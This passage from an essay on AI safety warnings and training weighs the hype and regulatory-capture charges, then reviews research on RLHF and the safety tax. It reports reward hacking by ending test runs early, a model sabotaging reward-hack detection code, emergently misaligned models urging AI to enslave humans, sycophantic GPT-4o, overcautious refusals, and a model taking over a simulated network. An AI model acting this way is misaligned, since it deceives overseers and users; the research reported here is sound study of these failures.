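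Seymour is right that the word can mislead, but his argument doesn't settle what the systems will do. A chess program has no desires, yet it reliably protects its king, and an opponent who assumes otherwise will lose. Resisting shutdown is likewise a behaviour, and researchers can test for it without deciding whether the agent wants anything.

### GPT-2

The critics' favourite early example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described a network with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, trained on text from 8 million web pages. It could continue almost any opening, and one sample was a news story about unicorns that spoke English. On familiar subjects, about half of its attempts were reasonable, though it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI released a much smaller version and withheld the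 full one because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic, helped write the post.

MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers called OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model a smart precaution and others called it a publicity stunt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, took no side on the decision itself but thought OpenAI had handled it badly, and warned of the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up. Even a former OpenAI intern who discussed the accusations of hype in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) admitted that the model's story about unicorns had shocked him. As recently as 2016, he had searched the output of his own dialogue systems for a single plausible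 sentence.

OpenAI then released the model in four sizes over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the policy, explains that the gaps gave researchers time to study the risks of each size before the next appeared. In one study at Cornell University, a person picked out the better GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would, and 72% of a group of readers found them credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extra training could make the model produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

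OpenAI's detector for GPT-2's text shows why the problem was real. It recognised about 95% of what the full model wrote. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one article in a thousand came from GPT-2, fewer than one in 50 of the flagged articles would be synthetic. By August 2019, however, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so keeping the model secret could delay its spread only briefly. When OpenAI released the full model that November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

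Olson concludes that nothing happened, except that people grew more curious about OpenAI. She is right that the feared wave of fake news didn't follow. But she also writes that OpenAI had called the model too dangerous for general release, and the original announcement was more cautious. In it, OpenAI described the decision as an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay that urged the company to publish the model, attributes the phrase "too dangerous to release" to the media coverage. The episode shows that a modest precaution can bring enormous publicity. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI planned the publicity, since the company listed the model's silly mistakes in the same post and other researchers criticized its caution for months.

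### Claude Mythos Preview

Seven years later, in April 2026, Anthropic made a much stronger claim when it announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Many of the flaws were zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic withheld the model from general sale. Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations, including Apple and Amazon, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

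Olson thought Anthropic's warnings repeated the GPT-2 story, this time with a slick video and from a company preparing to sell shares. She called the evidence unsettling but said outsiders could hardly judge how far the warnings were scaremongering without seeing the model. Anthropic couldn't safely publish the details others needed to check its count of flaws, because most of the flaws were still unrepaired.

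The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did have access and published its own evaluation that month. In one set of exercises, a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden string of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, doing so in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

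With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at 95% confidence. The simulated network also had no defenders trying to stop the attack, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

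Another challenge came from AISLE, which sells its own AI security tools. It gave small, cheap models the passages of code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and they spotted many of them. AISLE concluded that Anthropic's lead came more from the software and expertise around its model than from the model itself. But the test left out much of the hard work, because the models didn't have to find those passages among millions of lines of code.

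Mythos is thus a poor example of criti-hype, which requires an inflated claim, because government testers confirmed that the model was unusually good at breaking into computers. It can still support Serazio's weaker charge, since a true warning can be an excellent advertisement, so evidence that the warnings are accurate won't refute him. It would count against him if a company kept repeating its warnings after they had begun to drive away customers or investors, or if warnings came from people with nothing to sell. The AI researcher David Krueger made the latter point to a Canadian parliamentary committee, saying that the concerns are decades old and began before OpenAI or Anthropic existed (openparliament.ca). The companies therefore didn't invent the fear, though they may still use it.

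The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) cites reports that a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, which became public in September 2026, warned of "existential risks to humanity". The purpose of the warning is unclear. A reader of Serazio may see it as purely a sales pitch, but American companies list dangers in a prospectus partly because shareholders can sue over those they leave out, so lawyers would probably have wanted the warning included regardless of its marketing value.

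### Bootleggers and Baptists

The charge of regulatory capture concerns what a company can gain from government, and its usual model is a 1983 article by the economist Bruce Yandle about American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors one day a week. The two groups didn't need to meet or like each other, since the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws and the bootleggers gave them quieter kinds of support.

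The bootleggers care most about what kind of rule the Baptists get. After the United States Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new coal-fired power stations had to install expensive equipment to remove sulphur from their smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air. Mining interests in the eastern states, whose coal was high in sulphur, wanted power stations to have no reason to switch to cleaner western coal. A limit on emissions would have suited the environmental groups just as well, but it would have let power stations comply by making that switch.

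Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" model to AI in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved suppliers, protected from competition by start-ups and open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. A month earlier, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had suggested to the US Senate that a government agency should license the most capable models. Licensing tends to favour large firms because much of the cost of complying is fixed. A cost of $10 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but all the revenue of one that earns $10 million.

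Andrew Ng made the charge more directly in October 2023, when he told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models, and that lobbyists were using the fear as a weapon. In October 2025, after Clark published an essay about his fear of the technology, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said hurt start-ups.

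Unlike Yandle, Andreessen suggests that people who take a salary or a grant to raise the alarm are probably bootleggers too. This weakens his version, because almost everyone who studies a danger full time is paid by somebody. Hardly anyone would then count as a Baptist, however strong the evidence of their sincerity. The model also applies to both sides of a political fight. For example, programmers may defend open-source AI because they believe in it, while an investor in start-ups benefits from their campaign.

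*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a report from the free-market Abundance Institute, also looks for the incentives behind AI alarm but grants that the systems can pose real threats. Its caution is sensible, because a rule may protect both the public and the firms that asked for it. Safety rules for airliners, for example, protected passengers but also made it harder to start an airline.

Yandle's model is at least testable. If the warnings are a bid for regulatory capture, the companies that issue them should support rules that burden smaller rivals and resist rules that bind only themselves. A company campaigning for a costly law that exempts small developers would be evidence against the charge. *Ask Me Anything ◕‿◕* (Bareis, 2026), a study of how chatbots became famous, mentions the awkward case of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety tests and imposed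 liability for the largest models. Campaigners worried about extinction helped draft it, but large technology companies lobbied against it and the governor vetoed it. Lobbying records can show whether this was typical (see "Whether the warnings are sincere and whom they serve").

### Attention, authority and blame

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, have long argued that talk of extinction is a distraction. In March 2023 an open letter asked all laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. Bender, Gebru and two colleagues replied that the people and companies deploying these systems were already causing harm. They cited the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without consent, the spread of synthetic text and images, and the concentration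 of power. They thought a letter about "nonhuman minds" that might replace us left out the people and companies responsible for these harms.

Part of the charge is that safety talk takes up the limited attention of legislators and newspapers. Bareis studied company websites, statements by technology leaders and New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024. He argues that the extinction letters of 2023 pushed aside questions about who owns the data and the models. He also traces the warnings to a major speech in September 2023, in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI". This shows that the message reached the top of government, but a reading of texts can't show whether politicians would otherwise have discussed data ownership or just discussed AI less.

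The science writer Philip Ball writes in Prospect that the warnings of September 2026 also gave insiders authority. Reporters assumed that the people who build AI must know best what it will do, and he found "remarkably" little questioning of where the claims came from. Bender told him that the news media treat people in the industry as experts whether they praise AI or fear it, but label critics "sceptics". *The AI Con*, her book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, discusses the enthusiasts and the prophets of doom together, according to an interview with KQED. The complaint about insiders' authority has some force, because an engineer who can train a model may know very little about how armies, hospitals or parliaments would respond to it, and any forecast of extinction depends on those responses.

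The insiders' numbers are open to a similar objection. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calls such estimates "prophecies" in the Los Angeles Times because each depends on assumptions that nobody can test. He and his colleagues studied how AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They found large obstacles on every route but couldn't rule extinction out. Anyone who says the chance is practically zero also relies on untestable assumptions.

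According to the same newspaper column, reporters who write that agents have "gone rogue" blame the wrong culprit, and their readers may overlook the managers who encouraged risky behaviour and then stopped watching. People can accept this argument, as they can LeCun's complaint about leaky sandboxes, and still worry about the agents.

Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that hype itself already causes harm, because exaggerated claims about AI encourage armies and hospitals to use systems that aren't ready and make people who don't know the technology more likely to accept a wrong answer. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on systems that can't do what their makers promise, such as software said to read emotions from faces, similarly advises campaigners to ask first whether a system works at all. The claim that hype causes harm is probably the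 most useful part of the distraction charge, because investigators can check it case by case. For example, they could ask a hospital why it bought a diagnostic program and what its managers believed about it.

The distraction charge also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that concern about one danger reduces concern about another. Public alarm about extinction might make legislators more willing to pass laws on deepfakes or automated hiring, because AI as a whole has become a political issue. The charge would be weaker if laws and reporting on present harms grew along with the warnings, or if people who had just read about extinction worried as much as others about bias and lost jobs. Schneier on Security (2023) took a middle position, arguing that nobody should dismiss the nightmare scenarios out of hand but that they mustn't "strategically distract" from more immediate concerns.

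### Warning and racing

The last charge comes mostly from people who think the danger is real. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that Jacob Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" in his resignation post. A Current Affairs article concludes, in the words of its title, *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*. Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety at the leading laboratories since 2023. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" development. Bareis points out that no company paused after the open letters of 2023.

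In *Dear AI Companies*, published in June 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport, who is himself sceptical of the warnings, argued that if the companies believe what they say, they should stop and use everything they have to make their competitors stop too; otherwise, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. In September, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, and his colleague Samuel Marks wrote that senior staff tended to be the most worried. Newport was stunned that they could say so and show no interest in stopping.

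Companies usually reply that stopping alone would achieve little. Suppose executives put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if every company races, 9% if only theirs stops, and 2% if all stop. They would want a general halt but still refuse to go first. On these invented numbers, Newport has a good answer, because one percentage point of eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths, which is a lot to accept for market share.

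The reply is stronger if the executives believe that their own company makes the race safer, so that the chance of catastrophe would rise to 11% if it left. Seymour describes this as the industry's standing justification, that worse people will build the technology if conscientious people don't. The belief could be true, but it is very convenient for anyone who holds it, and outsiders can't check the 11% figure. It is easier to check whether a company meets Newport's other demand, which is to work hard for a halt that binds everyone if it believes its own warnings. Krueger told the Canadian committee that the chief executives want something to defuse the race but generally don't believe that anything can.

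The claim that AI companies don't act on their warnings would be weaker if there were even one clear case of a company giving up something valuable for safety, such as the release of a finished model, when no customer or court had forced it to. Broken promises would support the charge that safety talk is mostly rhetoric (see "Whether companies do what they promise").

### Charges that conflict

Critics often make several of these charges at once, but two of them can't both be true. The charge of regulatory capture requires the warnings to persuade legislators, since a company gains nothing until the law passes, while the charge of empty words implies that the warnings change nothing. A critic can avoid the conflict by saying that a company lobbies for rules on others while changing nothing in its own laboratories. But then the talk is effective lobbying rather than empty words, and any rule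 it produces may bind the company too.

Critics who allege capture and critics who allege distraction expect opposite results. Andreessen and Sacks fear that the warnings will bring too much regulation. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, fears that governments that regulate "around a future fantasy" will give up on governing the technology they already have. Both fears could come true if, for example, a country licensed advanced models and ignored software that monitors workers. But evidence that warnings lead to strict general laws on AI would support Andreessen's case and weaken Stilgoe's.

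The charge that safety talk is marketing depends on fear staying within bounds. Enough fear may impress investors, but too much may lead a government to ban the product. According to the Los Angeles Times, politicians responded to the warnings of September 2026 by competing to propose limits on AI research. Companies trying to advertise their products would be unlikely to want that response, and companies seeking regulatory capture would want it only if they could control the content of the limits.

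Some critics of the industry think that hype is the wrong complaint. *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* argues that ending all the exaggeration would solve hardly any problems, because they come from the political projects that AI serves. A surveillance system that works perfectly is worse for the people it watches than one that fails. On this view, critics who keep insisting that AI doesn't work will have no argument left when it does.

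The deepest disagreement is about sincerity. Seymour thinks Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, while Newport leaves open the possibility that the companies don't. Proof that executives are sincere would clear them of cynicism, but it would make the charge that their words are empty more serious, because they would be building something they believe might kill everyone.

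## Whether training a model to be useful also makes it safe

Whether useful models are also safe depends on how they are trained, not on whether executives are sincere. Researchers have been measuring this since at least 2022, and their results support the technical version of the built-in view for some kinds of harm and contradict it for others.

### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the method that made chatbots usable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, which could only continue a text. The resulting model, InstructGPT, followed instructions, and ChatGPT grew out of it.

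OpenAI began by hiring about 40 contractors to write good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts. It then trained GPT-3 to predict those answers, just as the model had learned to predict web pages.

Next came comparisons. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. A separate network, the reward model, learned from these pairs to give every answer a score. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y*₁ and a rejected answer *y*₂, training lowers this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

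loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))

Here *r* is the score, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts a difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the reward model predicts an 88% chance that a person would choose it, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the predicted chance is 12% and the loss is 2.13.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. It maximises the average of

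*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*))

where π is the probability that the model now gives to the answer and π₀ is the probability it gave after the demonstrations. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. At OpenAI's setting of β = 0.02, an answer that has become 1,000 times more likely loses about 0.14 points. People liked the results less when OpenAI removed the penalty, and also when it made the penalty a hundred times larger.

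The penalty is necessary because a reward model only approximates human judgement, and does so badly on text unlike its training data. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured this at Anthropic. They divided their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a language model to score well on one of the two. Its scores from both reward models rose until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training scored it higher than the other did, which showed that the language model was now partly exploiting that reward model's mistakes.

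Neither formula has a term for helpfulness or harm. The preferred answer is whichever one people chose. The model gets better at explaining how to bake bread if they choose correct recipes over wrong ones, and it learns to refuse requests for nerve gas if they choose refusals over recipes. The same procedure can therefore teach both helpfulness and safety, but it teaches only what the comparisons contain, so someone has to decide to collect comparisons about dangerous requests.

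### What InstructGPT gained and lost

The gain in usefulness was large. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When Ouyang and colleagues compared the two at 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the supplied text, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The reinforcement learning for the largest model used less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3. Any company with customers would have a commercial reason to do this training, which also gives the public a more truthful model.

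The results on harm were worse, because OpenAI had told its contractors to put helpfulness first during training, even when a request might be harmful. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. The advantage disappeared without that instruction, and when the models were told to be as offensive as possible, the largest InstructGPT had an average toxicity score of 0.40, against 0.29 for GPT-3. In one example, chosen to illustrate the problem, someone asked how to steal from a grocery shop. GPT-3 wrote a list of similar questions, while InstructGPT gave practical tips. GPT-3 was harmless here only because it was bad at following instructions, so training the model to follow them made it more harmful in this case.

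InstructGPT also lost some abilities. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the capability, speed or money that a developer gives up to make a model safer or better aligned. On a reading test called SQuADv2, with a few solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 69.8 before reinforcement learning and 52.0 after it. OpenAI brought the score back to 69.9 by also training the model on ordinary web text during reinforcement learning. On French-to-English translation, the score fell from 39.9 to 26.6, and the same fix raised it to 36.8. The fix helped much less on DROP, a test of arithmetic and logic over short passages. Without solved examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, and the model trained with the fix scored 15.2.

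OpenAI was training for helpfulness, so this alignment tax was hardly a result of making the model safer. It happens when a network with a wide range of skills gets further training on a narrower range. Ouyang and colleagues worried about it because developers will be tempted to use an unaligned model if alignment makes models less capable.

### Helpful against harmless

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tried to train models to be both useful and safe. In one set of conversations, workers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two answers. In another, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful answer, which the researchers then trained models to avoid. The initial dataset had about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm.

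A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data picked the less harmful answer far less than half the time, and one trained only on the harm data did equally badly at picking the more helpful answer. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the two goals were opposed in these conversations. This is to be expected, because a thorough answer to a would-be bank robber is both more helpful and more harmful. The result rules out the simplest form of the technical version, in which any training for usefulness also makes a model safe.

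A reward model could still learn to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness from a mixture of the data, and larger models did this better. When the researchers multiplied the weight on harmlessness by ten, the smallest model, with 13 million parameters, became 7.4% less accurate at judging helpfulness, while the largest, with 52 billion, became only 1.5% less accurate. Presumably the larger model was better at telling reasonable requests from dangerous ones, so there was less of a trade-off between the two goals.

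The alignment tax depended on size in the same way. Small models did worse on a wide variety of tests after the training. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on questions given without solved examples and held steady when examples were included. Their programming also improved a little, though a well-written prompt gave models without this training a slightly larger gain. A later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), found that a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was significantly more harmless than one trained only on helpfulness data. So developers had to deliberately teach a large model of 2022 to refuse harmful requests, but doing so caused almost no loss that standard tests could detect.

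Safety training could make models too cautious. Some of Anthropic's early models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to their data, in which workers had marked the worse answer in harmful conversations. The models therefore learned what to avoid but never saw a skilful reply to a dangerous request. A flat refusal scored well and was easy to learn. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved the problem.

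### Approval as a target

The Anthropic team also found a flaw that had little to do with dangerous requests. They tested a large reward model on pairs of answers written to check its judgement, and it picked the intended answer 86% of the time. In its three most confident mistakes, it scored a fluent, thorough but misleading answer much higher than one that admitted ignorance. It had learned this from the preferences of people, who like confident answers.

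A similar weakness reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised terrible ideas and encouraged people's anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The following month, OpenAI explained in "Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy" that it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Automated tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway.

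Defenders of the built-in view can cite this case as support, since a flattering model was a bad product and its maker withdrew it quickly. But users' approval had caused the fault, and users in the trial had liked the flattering model. The fault came to light because the flattery was so extreme. A model that flattered users a little less might please them for years, and Zuckerberg's argument that people won't want misaligned agents would give no reason to expect anyone to fix it.

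### The safety tax on reasoning models

Since late 2024, the most capable systems have been reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Developers often train them on problems whose final answers a program can check, such as equations, and reward correct answers. This reward doesn't measure whether an answer might harm anyone.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested what this does to a model and how repairing the damage affects its reasoning. They used s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made from an ordinary chat model. They measured its average accuracy on three sets of hard mathematics and science questions. They also asked it 1,000 harmful questions and had another model judge how many of the answers were harmful. Then they gave it safety training on 1,000 examples. One set, DirectRefusal, paired harmful questions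 with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contained long reasoning about each request.

| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made the model much more capable and more than three times as likely to give harmful answers. Safety training with DirectRefusal took only about ten minutes on eight chips and removed nearly all the harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it was built from.

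The tax would probably be smaller for a careful company than these figures suggest. Every DirectRefusal example showed the model the same brief train of thought, so five passes through them may have taught it to stop thinking, even about mathematics. The training also included no mathematics to maintain the skill, although InstructGPT had shown that mixing old material with new helps. Some of the harm was also mild, and the example Huang and colleagues print is a question about a Spanish swear word.

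Safety training can also reduce a model's accuracy without making it safer. When the same team gave SafeChain training to another reasoning model, LIMO32B, its accuracy on the science questions fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Several groups have tried to reduce the loss of skills that safety training can cause. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while safety training changes the rest. Another approach is to merge models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that merging did best in a study of skills lost when models are trained on human feedback, though even the better methods left a slight loss.

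Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, claim to have eliminated the tax. They define it as max(*J*₀ − *J*, 0), where *J*₀ is reasoning performance before safety training and *J* is performance afterwards. On that definition, DirectRefusal cost s1.1-32B 30.9 points and SafeChain cost it 7.1. Their method trains on safety and reasoning problems together. At every step, it calculates one change to the parameters that would improve safety, *s*, and another that would improve reasoning, *g*. If the two conflict, which means that their inner product *s*·*g* is negative, it removes the conflicting part of the safety change:

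*s*′ = *s* − (*s*·*g* / |*g*|²) *g*

Suppose a model has just two parameters, and reasoning improves in the direction (1, 0) and safety in the direction (−1, 2). Their inner product is −1, so the method changes the safety step to (0, 2), which no longer reduces reasoning. The new step is about 89% as long as the old one and improves safety less. Sun and colleagues limit that loss by choosing reasoning problems that conflict with safety as little as possible. The guarantee that reasoning won't suffer holds only approximately, for small steps and for the kinds of reasoning in the training data. Still, they report better safety, fewer needless refusals and no loss of general reasoning on models with between 1.5 billion and 671 billion parameters. If others confirm these results, the loss of reasoning from safety training will look like a fault of crude methods. But the method needs four separate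 safety rewards and a specially selected set of problems, so developers would have to pursue its benefits deliberately.

Reasoning can even help with safety once developers train for it, because a model that works through a request before answering has more opportunity to recognise a dangerous one. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study from Huawei, compared how well 32 models resisted attempts to make them misbehave, and the three safest were all reasoning models. This doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because their developers also gave them different safety training, but it does show that the jump from 16.7% to 60.4% isn't inevitable.

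### Trouble with the measurements

All these percentages rely on automated judges, which make mistakes. Canadian government researchers examined such judges in a study of fine-tuning, the further training that businesses use to adapt a model to their own tasks. Earlier studies had found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's refusals, which would be evidence against the technical version. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets and asked them 1,840 dangerous questions after each pass through the data.

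Safety usually fell during the first two training passes, then recovered as the models learned their new task well. By the end, the two largest models gave about as many harmful answers as before, and one of the others gave fewer. Only the smallest became more harmful on average. A business or researcher that stops training early could therefore reach a more pessimistic conclusion about safety than one that continues until the model performs the task well.

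Some of the apparent loss of safety came from how the answers were judged. Models trained on multiple-choice questions began to answer everything with a single letter, including requests for help with crimes. The judge, a model called Llama Guard, rated many of these letters unsafe, even though they showed a lack of capability rather than a lack of safety. A different judge, which looked for refusals, gave different results. A reported safety tax of a few points may therefore be due as much to the judge as to the model, though no such error could plausibly explain a fall from 60.4% to 0.8%.

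### Misbehaviour that spreads

In most of these experiments, the harm is that the model complies with a harmful request. In "Emergent Misalignment" (February 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model can also give harmful answers to ordinary questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time. For instance, it said that AI should enslave humans, or gave advice that could injure the user. The original GPT-4o never did so on the same questions.

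Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a security class. So the flawed code alone didn't cause the effect. Apparently it mattered that the examples showed an assistant deceiving the person it was supposed to help, and the model generalised from that deception to other malicious behaviour.

*Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026, which reported rates of up to 50% in newer models. By then, other researchers had produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice or reckless financial tips. A team at OpenAI found patterns of activity inside the affected models that corresponded to a "toxic persona", and showed that training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour.

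This gives some support to the built-in view. If bad conduct spreads from one area to others, good conduct may spread as well, and a developer wouldn't have to anticipate every situation. But a defect in one part of a product, which a company might regard as a minor quality problem, can also lead to misconduct in an area nobody thought to test.

### Models that learned to cheat

Betley and his colleagues had chosen the insecure code deliberately. Anthropic studied whether the same thing could happen in ordinary commercial training, and published the results in November 2025 as "Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL". Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes a set of tests can end the test run early with the exit code that signals success.

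The researchers gave a model documents that described such tricks and then trained it on real coding tasks that Anthropic had used before and knew to be vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training, its behaviour worsened on tests unrelated to cheating. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time, although they had not trained it to do this.

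They then applied standard safety training with human feedback, using ordinary chat conversations. The model behaved well in similar conversations, so anyone who checked only those would have concluded that the training had worked, but it continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent. This is close to what Christiano feared in 2019, a system that satisfies its testers without sharing their aims. The result means that the kind of failure he described can arise from a recognisable version of product training. It doesn't prove his fear, because the researchers had taught the model the tricks and chosen tasks that rewarded them, and they caught the misbehaviour with fairly simple tests.

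Three remedies helped. Preventing the cheating prevented the wider misbehaviour, and so did safety training on more varied situations. The third and oddest remedy was to tell the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. As with the class on security, the explanation seems to be that the model isn't being deceptive when it uses a trick it has permission to use. Anthropic said it had begun to use this technique in training Claude.

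Here safety and business interests largely coincide. Customers don't want programs that fake their test results, and a company that fixes the problem for them also removes a source of worse behaviour. But the company has to notice the cheating first. Cheating raises a model's score, so a developer who watches only the score will think training is going well.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, and anyone who can download the model can train the refusals away. In "Deep Ignorance" (August 2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered text useful for making biological weapons out of the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power for training, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of training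 on the missing material, totaling 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. In the same month, Anthropic reported that filtering out information about weapons of mass destruction cut a model's above-chance performance on that material by about a third without harming its general abilities.

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that appears in its prompt, so an agent with a search engine may find what the filter removed. Filtering also suits biology better than computer security. A company can remove papers on dangerous viruses and still sell a good office assistant, but removing the knowledge needed to break into computers would also remove what programmers need to protect them.

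### What comes free and what costs

Ordinary product work reliably fixes faults that annoy paying customers. It has made models follow instructions better and invent fewer facts, and it gives developers a reason to stop agents from faking their results. It also corrects flattery, at least when the flattery is blatant enough to embarrass the company. For these properties, the technical version of the claim is roughly right, and producing them would not require a separate safety field.

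A larger group of properties is easy to add but not automatic. Refusing requests for weapons, filtering pretraining data and changing a line in a training prompt take little computing power and sacrifice little capability, at least in large models. But a company that doesn't ask for these properties gets a model like InstructGPT, which helps whoever is typing. In each of these cases, somebody first had to imagine a harm that no customer had complained about, and then look for it. Leveson's analysts do the same work before anyone builds the reactor. The ease of the remedy is no evidence that developers will do this work unprompted.

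Usefulness and safety conflict when the same ability serves good and bad purposes. A model that refuses every question about viruses will frustrate vaccine researchers, and one that answers them all will eventually help someone dangerous. Better training can help a model tell these people apart only if their requests differ, and often they won't, as with Narayanan and Kapoor's persuasive email. Convenient features can create the same conflict. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* warns about services that let users write the opening words of the model's answer, which helps programmers but is also an effective way around refusals. A company that removes such a feature loses something its customers value, and it will still have to decide whether to do so even if training methods improve.

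## Whether more capable models score as safer

Experiments such as *Safety Tax* follow one model at a time while researchers change its training. The technical version of the built-in view also implies that, across models, the more capable ones should be safer. To test this, researchers need measures of capability and safety, and a good number of models. They have fairly good measures of capability, but several well-known safety benchmarks actually measure capability.

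### One number for capability

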